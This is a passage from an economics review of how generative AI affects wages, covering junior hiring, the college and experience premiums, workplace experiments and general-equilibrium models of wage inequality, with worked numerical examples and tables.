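| All workers, 10th percentile | $14.00 | $14.00 | 0 |
| All workers, median | $26.80 | $27.20 | +1.5% |
| All workers, 90th percentile | $52.00 | $52.40 | +0.8% |

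Five of the six percentiles rise even though nobody gets a raise. Average pay rises from $40.20 to $41.40 in the exposed occupation and stays the same elsewhere, so someone comparing pay before and after would attribute a 3% increase to AI.

The effect on inequality depends on where the missing juniors would have been in the earnings distribution. They were at the bottom of the exposed occupation, so its 90/10 ratio falls from 2.33 to 2.14 without them. Among all workers, they earned more than most people in less exposed jobs, so the 10th percentile doesn't move and the 90/10 ratio rises slightly, from 3.71 to 3.74. The 50/10 ratio rises and the 90/50 ratio falls a little. If the six juniors took cleaning jobs instead, the bottom of the distribution would change as well.

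Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to get around the problem by looking separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for young workers. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. These comparisons are better than the simple average, but the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The records also can't include the pay that missing juniors would have received.

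It is still unclear whether AI caused the employment gap. Employment in exposed occupations rose sharply during the pandemic relative to other occupations, and for young workers this relative employment was already falling before ChatGPT. By late 2022 it was back at its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 17 percentage points below that level, which a return to normal wouldn't explain. Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. Adjusting for how many graduates an occupation employs reduces the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations from 18% to 9%. A national survey also showed a gap of about 2% from 2022 to 2024, compared with about 13% in the payroll data.

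In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for it. Employers might be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to replace junior workers later, and comparing workplaces by their current chatbot use would miss this.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people in the same occupation, Azar and colleagues compare occupations, and Makridis and Johnston compare industries between states. All three results could be right if AI reduced pay in exposed occupations generally, did not reward the individuals who used it, and moved people into better-paid work. Individual and general effects can differ, as Azar and colleagues find for starting pay. New hires who list AI skills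 on their CVs start on 8 to 9% more than similar colleagues, yet starting pay falls in jobs where those skills become more common.

Makridis and Johnston argue that pay in Denmark responds slowly to AI because collective agreements cover about 82% of workers, compared with about 12% in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard report that most workers in the 11 occupations they studied negotiate pay with their employers every year. They found no larger effect on software developers, whose pay is flexible, than on teachers, whose pay is set centrally.

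Some of the remaining difference between the studies comes from the periods they cover. The Danish records stop in December 2024, while Azar and colleagues' estimated effects on starting pay grew each year through 2026. Starting pay also responds faster than the pay of existing staff. If starting pay falls by 10%, a fifth of workers are new and other workers' pay is unchanged, average pay falls by about 2%.

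Azar and colleagues find a clear fall in American starting pay for juniors, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear relationship between pay and AI exposure among young new hires. The Brynjolfsson study has the advantage of using actual salaries from payroll records, but those records overrepresent large firms. They also cover all industries, while the Azar result covers only knowledge-intensive ones. Without actual starting salaries for the same industries and levels of seniority, it is plausible but not established that AI has cut junior pay.

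None of these researchers estimated an effect at each percentile of all workers' pay, so the table's last column gives the closest thing they measured.

| Study | Population | AI measure | Period | Where the effect falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations | Survey of chatbot use, 2024 | Pay records to December 2024 | No effect on average, or in any occupation |
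| Azar and colleagues, 2026 version | American knowledge-intensive industries | Exposure of tasks | 2018 to June 2026 | Starting pay lower for juniors and, less so, for mid-level staff |
| Azar and colleagues, 2025 version | American firms | Exposure of each firm's staff | 2014–2025 | Starting pay lower for junior and mid-level staff, stable or higher for seniors |
| Makridis and Johnston | American industries by state | Exposure of each industry's staff | 2017–2024 | Hourly pay higher, most for graduates |
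| Edlich and Slok | 321 American occupations | Use of Claude | 2015–2025 | Pay lower in the worst-paid quarter of occupations, no significant effect in the best-paid |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time workers at ADP's client firms | Exposure of tasks and use of Claude | 2021 to June 2026 | Fewer workers aged 22 to 25, little change in base pay |

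## Whether AI repeats the skill premium of the computer age

From about 1980 American graduates pulled further ahead of other workers, and many economists credit computers. The argument that AI will do the same has three premises:

1. AI makes skilled workers more productive relative to less-skilled ones.
2. Workers who become more productive earn more.
3. The supply of skilled workers grows too slowly to cancel the effect.

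If all three premises hold, the skill premium rises. The second is built into the skill-premium equation, which assumes that employers pay workers what their last hour adds to output. There are reasons to doubt each premise in the case of AI, and the American graduate premium has been falling since 2022.

### Who gains most in experiments

Most studies that compare people doing the same tasks with and without AI find that it helps weaker performers more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant introduced for 5,172 customer-support agents at one company. Trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, it suggested questions and explanations while agents dealt with customers. Agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled solved about 30% more, while the most experienced hardly improved.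 Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

The assistant probably passed on the methods of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, even found signs that AI disrupted how top agents worked.

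Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders scored 18% higher, and the differences between workers shrank. Other experiments gave similar results. Among 758 management consultants, AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. Among 4,867 software developers, a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced.

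These results concern inequality between people in the same job. The skill premium is the pay gap between graduates and everyone else, and Noy and Zhang's participants had all been to college. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) compared education groups directly in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The less-educated group had finished high school but had either never started a university or other tertiary course or completed less than half of one. The more-educated group had completed more than half. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's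 GPT-4.1.

| Average score | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-educated group | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More-educated group | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

Scores are in standard deviations from the average of less-educated people without AI. Access to the assistant closed three-quarters of the gap between more- and less-educated people, and the remaining gap of 0.14 standard deviations could be due to chance. Less-educated people with AI did far better than more-educated people without it.

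Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, found that ChatGPT did not narrow performance gaps by education or occupation in a UK experiment. They encouraged about half of 1,041 adults to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Participants had to improve a rude email full of mistakes, judge how persuasive two articles on universal basic income were, and answer questions about a difficult text. ChatGPT raised scores on the three tasks by 0.61, 0.41 and 0.92 standard deviations, respectively. Graduates and non-graduates gained about equally, as did professionals and other workers. The clearest difference was by age, with people aged 35 or under gaining more than people over 50.

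The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Without AI, British graduates did significantly better than non-graduates only on the difficult text, so AI had little gap to close. Cruces and colleagues had piloted their task to make sure less-educated people would find it hard. The British participants also all had ChatGPT accounts already, when only 5,350 of the 34,211 people the polling company asked had one. Non-graduates who had signed up within a few months of ChatGPT's release were probably more at ease with such tasks than most non-graduates. The Argentine result is therefore better evidence of what AI can do when education makes a difference, but it doesn't show how often education makes that much difference at work.

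AI may favour skilled workers on harder tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments and found that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but that results are mixed on complex tasks, which have unclear goals or require a lot of background knowledge. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so their average result probably overstates how much AI narrows performance gaps in professional work.

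Cruces and colleagues list several contrary results, in which more skilled people benefited more. Among more than 160,000 software developers, only the experienced ones became noticeably more productive with AI. Kenyan entrepreneurs who received an AI business adviser made no more money on average, but the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost. In a university debating competition, AI helped the better debaters more. One explanation is that bad advice does harm when nobody checks it, and judging advice takes skill. The support agents' tool had learned from their own company's conversations, so they had less to judge.

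Economists widely cited a 2024 paper as evidence that AI helps the best scientists most, but its findings can no longer be relied on. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had helped researchers at a large American company discover 44% more new materials. MIT disavowed the paper on 16 May 2025 after an internal review, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor said they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

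### From one task to a whole job

AI could raise the relative productivity of graduates even if it always helped less-skilled people more on a given task. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the experiments give everyone the same task, whereas graduates and non-graduates mostly do different work.

Suppose writing and analysis take up 60% of a graduate's working time and 10% of a non-graduate's. AI cuts the time these tasks take by 20% for the graduate and by 40% for the non-graduate. The graduate saves 12% of the working week and the non-graduate saves 4%. If both use the saved time to do more of their usual work, their output per hour rises by 13.6% and 4.2%. Graduates' productivity relative to non-graduates rises by about 8.7 log points, which would raise the graduate premium by 2.5 log points if the elasticity of substitution were 1.4.

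The experiments don't refute the first premise, because they show that AI often narrows differences between workers on the same tasks, and the premium also depends on who does the tasks that AI affects. Lichtinger adds that the experiments mostly measure AI that helps workers and provide little evidence about AI that replaces them. If a company used AI to answer customers without any agents, the study of support agents wouldn't show how the agents' pay would change.

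### Why higher output may not raise pay

Many employers pay by job grade and length of service. Suppose a call centre pays new agents $18 an hour and agents with two years' service $24. AI makes the new agents 30% more productive and doesn't affect the others' productivity. The gap in output nearly disappears, but the experienced agents still earn a third more until the employer changes the pay scale. The employer could then raise the lower rate, or hold down the higher one because experience is now worth less to it. Either would narrow the gap, but only the first would make new agents better off.

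Employers may also keep the gain. In Denmark, chatbots hadn't raised pay even for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. In Makridis and Johnston's American data, workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output.

How people use AI may affect their power to ask for a raise. Among the Argentine participants who used the assistant, 64% pasted its text into their answer in full. Among those who got a lot of help, people who spent little time on the task scored about as well as people who spent more. But when Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just analysed, those who had spent little time scored about 0.67 standard deviations lower. A worker who only passes on the AI's answer is easy to replace, so an employer has little reason to pay more for the better work.

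On average, though, participants who had used AI did no worse once it was taken away. The less-educated group scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on the follow-up questions than similar people who never had the assistant, and the more-educated group scored about the same as its counterparts. The questions came right after the task and covered the same problem, so they don't show whether anyone learned a lasting skill.

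Gains also reach only people who use AI. Cruces and colleagues gave every treated participant the assistant and a short tutorial, and 81% of the less-educated and 86% of the more-educated used it. Use is much less equal without that help. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) reports a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work.

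The Argentine numbers give a rough idea of how unequal use can become before AI stops narrowing the gap. Access raised scores by 1.24 in the less-educated group and by 0.83 in the more-educated group. If only some people in each group had access, and the gain per person stayed the same, the gap would be

gap = 0.55 + 0.83 · (share of more-educated with AI) − 1.24 · (share of less-educated with AI)

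The gap is smaller than 0.55 only if the less-educated are at least two-thirds as likely to have AI as the more-educated. If 75% of the more-educated and 40% of the less-educated had AI, the gap would grow to about 0.68. In Census Bureau figures, 75% of Americans with a bachelor's degree had used AI in the past two months, compared with 33% of those without a high-school diploma. The comparison is rough, because these figures include use at home and everyone in the Argentine group had finished high school. But a difference in use this large could reverse the effect found in the experiment.

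In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas attributes much of the difference between experiments and ordinary workplaces to managers' encouragement and training, which participants in experiments get but many employees don't. The gaps in use could therefore shrink as AI becomes a normal part of work. In Haslberger and colleagues' sample, where everyone had an account, 31% of graduates and 27% of non-graduates used ChatGPT at least once a week.

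Direct evidence on pay is limited. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that the extra pay associated with exposure to generative AI is positive for workers with little education and shrinks as education rises. In the most competitive parts of the labour market, exposure is associated with lower pay. These results are what one would expect if AI helped less-educated people do harder work and compete with those already doing it.

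### How quickly the supply of skill can grow

A degree takes years, so the number of new graduates in the next few years depends largely on how many people are already at university. A rise in demand for graduates can therefore push up their pay for a decade or more. Employers in the computer age had no quick substitute for graduates, because a word processor didn't enable a typist to do a lawyer's work.

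Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that AI can reduce the expertise an occupation requires, allowing more people to enter it. The supply of qualified workers can then grow without anyone taking a degree. In their model, pay in an occupation rises as workers become more productive and falls as their skills become less scarce, so the net effect depends on which is stronger.

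Suppose customers buy 2% more of an occupation's work for each 1% that its price falls. Suppose also that AI makes each worker 20 log points more productive and lets new people enter the occupation.

| Growth in the number of workers | Growth in total output | Change in price | Change in pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −10 | +10 |
| 10 | 30 | −15 | +5 |
| 20 | 40 | −20 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | −25 | −5 |

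Each worker does 20 log points more work, and their pay changes by that amount minus the fall in the price of their work. If nobody new enters, pay rises by 10 log points, half of the productivity gain. If the number of workers grows by 30 log points, pay falls even though each worker is more productive.

Licences restrict entry to some well-paid occupations, and a paralegal with an excellent AI program still can't represent a client in court. Occupations without licences, such as marketing, programming and much of management, are less protected. Some entrants will be graduates from other fields, which would change pay differences among graduates without affecting the graduate premium much. The third premise is therefore weaker for AI than it was for computers, but how much weaker depends on how many employers will hire people without the usual qualifications, which Hosseini and Lichtinger's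 model can't determine.

### The graduate premium since 2022

*The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (September 2026), by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, reports that the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, although the three premises imply that it should rise. These figures are differences in log pay, so American graduates went from earning about 87% more than other workers to about 78% more. The data come from the Current Population Survey, the same household survey that Katz and Murphy used.

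A premium can fall because there are more graduates or because employers want them less. In the skill-premium equation, the growth of relative demand equals the growth of relative supply plus σ times the growth of the premium. If σ is 1.4, a fall of 5.1 log points in the premium means that relative demand fell unless the relative supply of graduates grew by at least 7.1 log points over the four years, or 1.8 a year. In the period Katz and Murphy studied, relative supply grew by about 4.5 log points a year.

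Azar and colleagues conclude that demand did fall, and describe this as the first sustained decline in a series that goes back to 1914. It follows that supply has been growing slowly, as the third premise requires. The premium fell anyway, so either the analogy with computers failed at one of the other two premises or something unrelated to AI outweighed it.

Comparing wage growth across occupations with different exposure to generative AI gives an estimate of how much of the fall AI might explain. By 2026, pay in fully exposed jobs had fallen 8.6 log points relative to pay in jobs with no exposure. Graduates are more likely to work in exposed jobs, so this lowered their relative pay. It accounts for about 28% of the fall in the premium, or 1.4 of the 5.1 log points. These figures imply that graduates' jobs score about 0.17 higher on average than other people's on an exposure scale from 0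 to 1.

Azar and colleagues call these patterns noncausal, and their method can only show an association. The 28% includes everything that slowed pay in exposed occupations after 2022, such as layoffs at technology firms, the rise in interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic. The fall in demand is broader still, because it is whatever remains of the change in the premium after accounting for supply, like the time trend in Katz and Murphy's regression. An author at Marginal Revolution, an economics blog that published the paper's abstract, wrote that AI probably did not cause the changes. If the 28% is right, other causes explain most of the fall.

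Some of those causes are probably older than ChatGPT. The premium had stopped growing by the early 2000s, a change that *What happened to the college wage premium?* (Camner McKay, 2025) and *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) both discuss.

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer an explanation that fits both periods. Using texts about new technologies, they found that a technology demands a lot of skill when it is new and less as it ages. Inventors produced new technologies faster from the 1970s, and the pace slowed in the 2000s. In their model, this wave raises the college premium by 32%, and the premium starts to fall in the 2010s as the technologies mature. By this account, AI arrived while the effect of computers was fading, and the recent fall in the premium is harder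 to blame on AI, because a new technology should favour skilled workers in its first years. Unless AI is an exception, it would have slowed the fall.

Evidence from within occupations points more directly to AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) estimates how much each extra year of schooling adds to pay among people in the same occupation. It uses 655,919 survey responses from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and law, with the least exposed, such as truck driving and waiting tables. Before ChatGPT, a year of schooling went with 7.5 log points more pay in the exposed occupations and 1.7 in the others. Afterwards, the schooling premium in the exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points relative to the others. A fall of that size would reduce the premium for four years of college from 30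 log points to about 27.8.

Their explanation is that schooling mostly provides codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down. AI supplies this knowledge cheaply, so employers pay a smaller premium for workers who have more of it. In this account, graduates can still become more productive, but they gain less than colleagues who started with less of that knowledge, as in the Argentine experiment.

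The estimate holds up in several checks. The difference in returns between the two groups of occupations was stable before November 2022, and there is no effect when the start of the pandemic is used as the date of the change. Without computing and mathematical occupations, the fall is 0.49. But when Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared two groups of occupations with little exposure, they found a fall in the return to schooling of similar size that began before ChatGPT. Something other than AI was therefore reducing the return to schooling in part of the labour market, and it may have affected the exposed occupations too.

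The result also depends on how researchers treat very high pay. Until early 2023, the survey recorded any weekly pay above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount. It then began recording the average pay of the top earners instead, which raised the figures for well-paid people without changing their actual pay. The new rule affects 11.5% of responses in the exposed occupations and 0.7% in the unexposed. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues applied the old limit to all years, the return to schooling fell by 0.53, but when they used the new figures as recorded, it fell by only 0.09. The second method gives everyone above the limit in a given month the same wage, so it hides pay differences at the top between people with more and less schooling.

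The change in how the survey records top earners' pay may explain why some researchers find a rising education premium instead. Absawy (2026), using the same survey, reports a rise in exposed occupations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that recording higher pay for top earners can produce such a rise artificially. The change can't easily explain the fall that Azar and colleagues report, because higher recorded pay for well-paid graduates would raise the measured premium.

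### Experience instead of education

AI may reward a different skill than computers did. Much of what experienced workers know is tacit, meaning they learned it by practice and can't easily write it down. An experienced negotiator can tell when the other side is about to give way, which no textbook reliably teaches. If AI supplies what people learn at university but not what they learn on the job, the premium on experience could rise while the premium on education falls.

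In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, written for the Dallas Fed, Davis measured the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners, in 205 American occupations. The median premium is 40%, but it ranges from below 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners to above 100% for lawyers, insurance underwriters and credit analysts. Occupations more exposed to AI tend to have higher premiums.

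AI exposure alone had no relationship with wage growth after 2022, but Davis found a relationship when he accounted for the experience premium. The table shows the change in an occupation's wage growth for each standard deviation increase in exposure.

| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in wage growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
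| Among the highest tenth | about +0.2 |

Davis interprets the codified tasks as the expert part of a beginner's job and the easy part of an experienced worker's, so automating them makes the beginner less valuable and gives the experienced worker more time for judgement. This applies Autor and Thompson's argument about expert and inexpert tasks within a single occupation.

Davis's figures don't quite show his conclusion that the return to experience is rising in exposed occupations. He uses a single experience premium for each occupation and doesn't follow it over time. He found that pay grew faster in exposed occupations where experience was already valuable, which could happen even if beginners and experienced workers got the same raises.

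The fall in junior hiring could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose two occupations each have 20 beginners earning $30 an hour and 80 experienced workers, who earn $60 in the first occupation and $33 in the second. If each occupation loses four beginners and nobody's pay changes, average pay rises by 1.9% in the first, from $54 to $55, and by 0.3% in the second. The occupation with the higher experience premium appears to have faster wage growth only because its beginners earned further below its average.

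Levy Yeyati and colleagues tracked the return to experience over time. In exposed occupations, the return to an additional year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years out of education, didn't change for people 15 years out, and fell by 0.12 log points for people 25 years out. They suggest that practical judgement became more valuable, which matters most early in a career because people learn fastest then, and that some of what people know later in a career is routines that AI has made obsolete.

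A higher return to early experience widens the pay gap between beginners and people who already have a few years of experience. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a graduate in an exposed occupation with 15 years' experience earned 3.2 log points less than they would have if pay there had changed as it did elsewhere. Their coefficients imply a loss of about 6 log points for a graduate with no experience and about 4 for one with 30 years. The larger loss for beginners is consistent with the fall in starting pay that Azar and colleagues found in more exposed jobs.

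This is compatible with the experiment with support agents, in which AI helped beginners catch up, because those beginners did the same work as their experienced colleagues and kept their jobs. In law or consulting, beginners often do the research and first drafts that AI can now do, and seniors do the work that depends on judgement. In these fields, AI can raise a beginner's output on any task while reducing what employers will pay for the tasks beginners usually get.

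The evidence is weaker for experience than for schooling. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores instead of the Felten index, the return to schooling still fell by 0.42 log points, but the rise in the return to early experience became much smaller. The late-career decline may have begun before ChatGPT. Employers have also been hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, so those they still hire may differ from earlier recruits, which could explain part of the early-career result.

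Even if the estimates are taken at face value, the changes are too small for experience to have replaced education as the rewarded skill. Before ChatGPT, a worker in an exposed occupation with 25 years of experience earned 26.8 log points more than one with five years. By these estimates, that gap has since grown by about one log point, while the gap associated with four more years of schooling has shrunk by about two.

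## Models of the whole labour market

Studies that compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs can't measure AI's effect on the whole wage distribution, because AI also changes pay in the other jobs. Suppose AI makes office work easier to learn, and kitchen staff leave for office jobs. Restaurants then have to pay more to fill the vacancies, even though AI hasn't changed kitchen work.

Hosseini and Lichtinger model American occupations and simulate what happens when AI lets people do work they weren't previously qualified for. The 10th-percentile wage rises by 4.5 log points when they calculate the effect on each occupation separately and hold the rest of the pay structure fixed, and by 10.1 log points when they let workers move and every wage adjust.

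Prices change too. If AI makes accounts cheaper to prepare, firms may buy more accounting or spend the savings on something else, and either choice shifts demand for workers who have never used AI.

Economists represent these effects with general-equilibrium models, sets of equations in which all wages, prices and job choices adjust together. They usually calibrate the model by choosing numbers that make it reproduce known facts, such as current pay in each occupation. Then they add AI and solve the equations again. Nothing else changes, so the difference between the two solutions is the effect of AI that no survey can observe. But economists have to assume what AI can do and how easily workers and employers adjust, and five recent models produce conflicting results.

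### Automation at the top of the pay scale

Rockall and colleagues compare AI with earlier automation in a model of Britain, where the two technologies differ mainly in whose tasks they take over. Using a survey of 28,588 employees from 2016 to 2020, they ranked occupations by exposure to AI and classed the top occupations, which account for 30% of hours worked, as exposed. They did the same with routine work to measure exposure to automation. Nearly half the workers with the lowest incomes were exposed to automation, compared with under 20% of those with high incomes. For AI, the figures are about 15% at the 10th percentile of income and 60% at the 90th.

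The model treats each percentile of the income distribution as a separate kind of worker with its own product. Each group's wage is

w = (1 − α) · η · Y / l

where Y is the economy's output, η is the share of spending that goes to the group's product, α is the share of the group's tasks that machines do, and l is the number of workers in the group. AI raises α for exposed groups, which lowers their pay, and raises Y, which increases everyone's.

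Suppose machines do 30% of the tasks in both a well-paid and a badly paid group. AI raises this to 40% in the well-paid group only, and output rises by 10.6%, as in Rockall and colleagues' main scenario. The badly paid group's wage then rises by 10.6%. The well-paid group benefits from the same growth but now does 60% of its tasks instead of 70%, so its wage falls by 5.2%.

This mechanism lowers the wage Gini coefficient by 1.73 points in the model. Automation between 1980 and 2014 raised the coefficient by 2.05 points, because it mostly took over low earners' tasks. The wealth Gini coefficient rises by 7.18 points with AI and 6.89 with automation. With AI, output rises by 10.6% but average wages rise by only 0.2%.

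If AI also complements some workers, their η rises. Suppose the two groups each start with half of all spending, and AI raises the well-paid group's share to 55%. The other group's share then falls to 45%, because the shares add up to 100%.

| Change in wage | AI only takes over tasks | AI also complements the well-paid group |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid group | −5.2% | +4.3% |
| Badly paid group | +10.6% | −0.5% |

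In this example, complementarity reverses the effect on inequality. Complementarity is weaker in Rockall and colleagues' calibration, but it still shrinks the fall in the wage Gini coefficient to 0.22 points. If it were slightly stronger among high earners, AI would probably widen wage inequality in this model too. When AI also raises productivity generally in the model, average wages rise by 1.6%, but the productivity gain does not change wage inequality because it raises everyone's pay by the same proportion.

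The results also depend on how firms decide to adopt AI. In the main scenario, firms use AI wherever it can do a task. Rockall and colleagues also modelled firms that adopt AI only if it saves money. Replacing highly paid workers saves the most, so AI spreads further in well-paid jobs. The wage Gini coefficient then falls by 3.91 points, the wealth Gini coefficient rises by 13.67 points, and average wages fall by 0.5%. This version treats exposure to AI purely as displacement, so it probably overstates how much wage inequality would fall.

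Workers in these simulations can't change occupation. In the three-worker example, the bookkeeper who lost the routine task took up cleaning and lowered the cleaner's pay. If displaced British professionals could also move into lower-paid work, some of their losses would fall on people who earn less, and wage inequality would narrow by less than 1.73 points.

### Skills, tasks and simplification

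In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers can change occupation and learn on the job. Each worker has a level of manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skill, and each task requires a level of each on a scale from 1 to 7. A worker who is d steps short on one skill does the task e^(−0.044·d²) times as fast as an otherwise identical worker who meets the requirement. They estimated this penalty from the test scores, wages and job histories of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979.

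Simplification lowers the requirement itself. The table shows what happens when AI lowers it by one step.

| Steps short of the requirement | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 95.7 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 83.9 | 95.7 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 24.6% |

People who already met the requirement gain nothing, and the others gain more the further they fell short.

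Althoff and Reichardt describe AI by having language models rate 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers 25.2% of their time on average and can do 22.4% of tasks alone, and the most common change in a skill requirement is a fall of one step. The 90/10 ratio falls by 13% in the slow scenario, 24% in the moderate one and 33% in the rapid one. By the Economic Policy Institute's figures, the American 90/10 ratio for hourly wages rose by about 28% between 1979 and 2025, so a fall of 24% would undo all of it.

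Average wages rise by 28% in the moderate scenario. Augmentation adds about 22%, automation adds 8% and simplification subtracts 3%. Simplification raises productivity at first, but people learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard, so easier tasks leave them with fewer skills later in their careers.

Without simplification, the 90/10 ratio would rise slightly. Simplification helps weaker workers catch up with colleagues in the same occupation and lets more people into well-paid occupations. Architecture and engineering, for example, has some of the largest gains in workers and the largest falls in average pay. Building cleaning and maintenance loses workers and has the largest rise in pay. The fall in engineers' average pay doesn't mean that every engineer earns less, since many are newcomers who earned less before.

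Augmentation and automation have little effect on inequality in this model because they help nearly everyone in an occupation equally. They could still help well-paid occupations more than others, but this would have a limited effect on relative pay. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between occupations at 1.57, so if an occupation becomes 10 log points more productive and employs the same number of people, its relative pay rises by only 3.6 log points. Customers get the rest of the gain through lower prices.

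These results assume that everyone adopts AI. In another version of the model, adoption uses up part of a worker's output, and firms decide for each worker whether it is worthwhile. It uses up 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. Althoff and Reichardt chose these numbers to match who used generative AI at work in 2024 within each occupation. In this version, the 90/10 ratio falls by 15% instead of 24%, and the gain in average wages shrinks to 0.3%.

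The 2024 costs are probably too high for a long-run forecast, because AI use at work has grown a lot since then. But the 6-point difference between slow and fast learners may be too small if people with little education also get less training or work for employers who invest less in AI. The comparison within occupations also leaves out differences between occupations.

Althoff and Reichardt found that job advertisements in the occupations they expected AI to simplify most began to use less specialised vocabulary after 2022. By early 2026, one standard deviation more predicted simplification was associated with a fall of 0.4 standard deviations in specialised vocabulary, relative to other occupations. This is some direct evidence that skill requirements are changing in the predicted direction, but it doesn't show that pay has followed. In some American data, starting pay in occupations more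 exposed to AI has fallen most for juniors, which one wouldn't expect if AI were mainly helping the least skilled.

### Productivity against scarcity

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, productivity gains raise an occupation's pay and new entrants lower it. Wage inequality rises in their main simulation, which applies both effects to every occupation at once. The model leaves out pay differences within occupations.

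The number of new entrants depends on how many people are just below the old requirement. AI can automate about 30% of the tasks in both university teaching assistants' and aerospace engineers' jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that AI would qualify nearly 30% more of the workforce to be teaching assistants and almost nobody more to be aerospace engineers. One reason is that very few people are close to being qualified engineers. Another is that AI takes over some of the assistants' harder tasks, such as grading, but mostly the engineers' easier ones, such as record-keeping.

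Time savings, in contrast, rise with expertise all the way to the top. The best-qualified workers therefore become much more productive without facing many new competitors. The table shows the gaps between percentiles of American pay, in log points.

| | 90/10 gap | 90/50 gap | 50/10 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 115.4 | 73.3 | 42.1 |
| AI only lowers entry requirements | 106.4 | 67.0 | 39.4 |
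| AI only raises productivity | 135.6 | 85.7 | 50.0 |
| Both | 124.0 | 78.9 | 45.1 |

Lower entry requirements reduce inequality in both halves of the distribution, but the productivity gains more than offset this. This result relies on an elasticity of substitution of 5 between occupations, compared with 1.57 in Althoff and Reichardt's model. Applied to two occupations instead of two groups of workers, the skill-premium equation gives these effects on relative pay, in log points:

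| Change in the occupation | Effect on pay if the elasticity is 5 | Effect on pay if the elasticity is 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 log points more productive | +8.0 | +3.6 |
| 10 log points more workers | −2.0 | −6.4 |
| Both | +6.0 | −2.7 |

When demand for an occupation's output is highly elastic, a small fall in price attracts many more customers, so the occupation can produce more and employ more workers without much loss of pay.

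Hosseini and Lichtinger also derive a condition for pay to rise more steeply with expertise. In a simplified version of their model, this happens if

(σ − 1) · GP > GS

where σ is the elasticity, GP is how fast productivity gains rise with expertise, and GS is how fast the percentage increase in qualified workers rises with it. They estimate GP at 0.036 and GS at 0.133. With σ at 5, the left side is 0.143 before rounding, only just above 0.133. The inequality reverses if σ is below about 4.7. The condition describes how pay differs between occupations with different requirements, which isn't quite the same as overall inequality, but it suggests that the result is sensitive to σ.

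Neither value is clearly right. Althoff and Reichardt's 1.57 is the midpoint of two published estimates, 1.34 and 1.81, while Hosseini and Lichtinger describe 5 as a standard value. Part of the difference may be justified because Hosseini and Lichtinger distinguish 923 occupations and Althoff and Reichardt only 93 groups, and customers can switch more easily between the work of two kinds of designer than between design and nursing.

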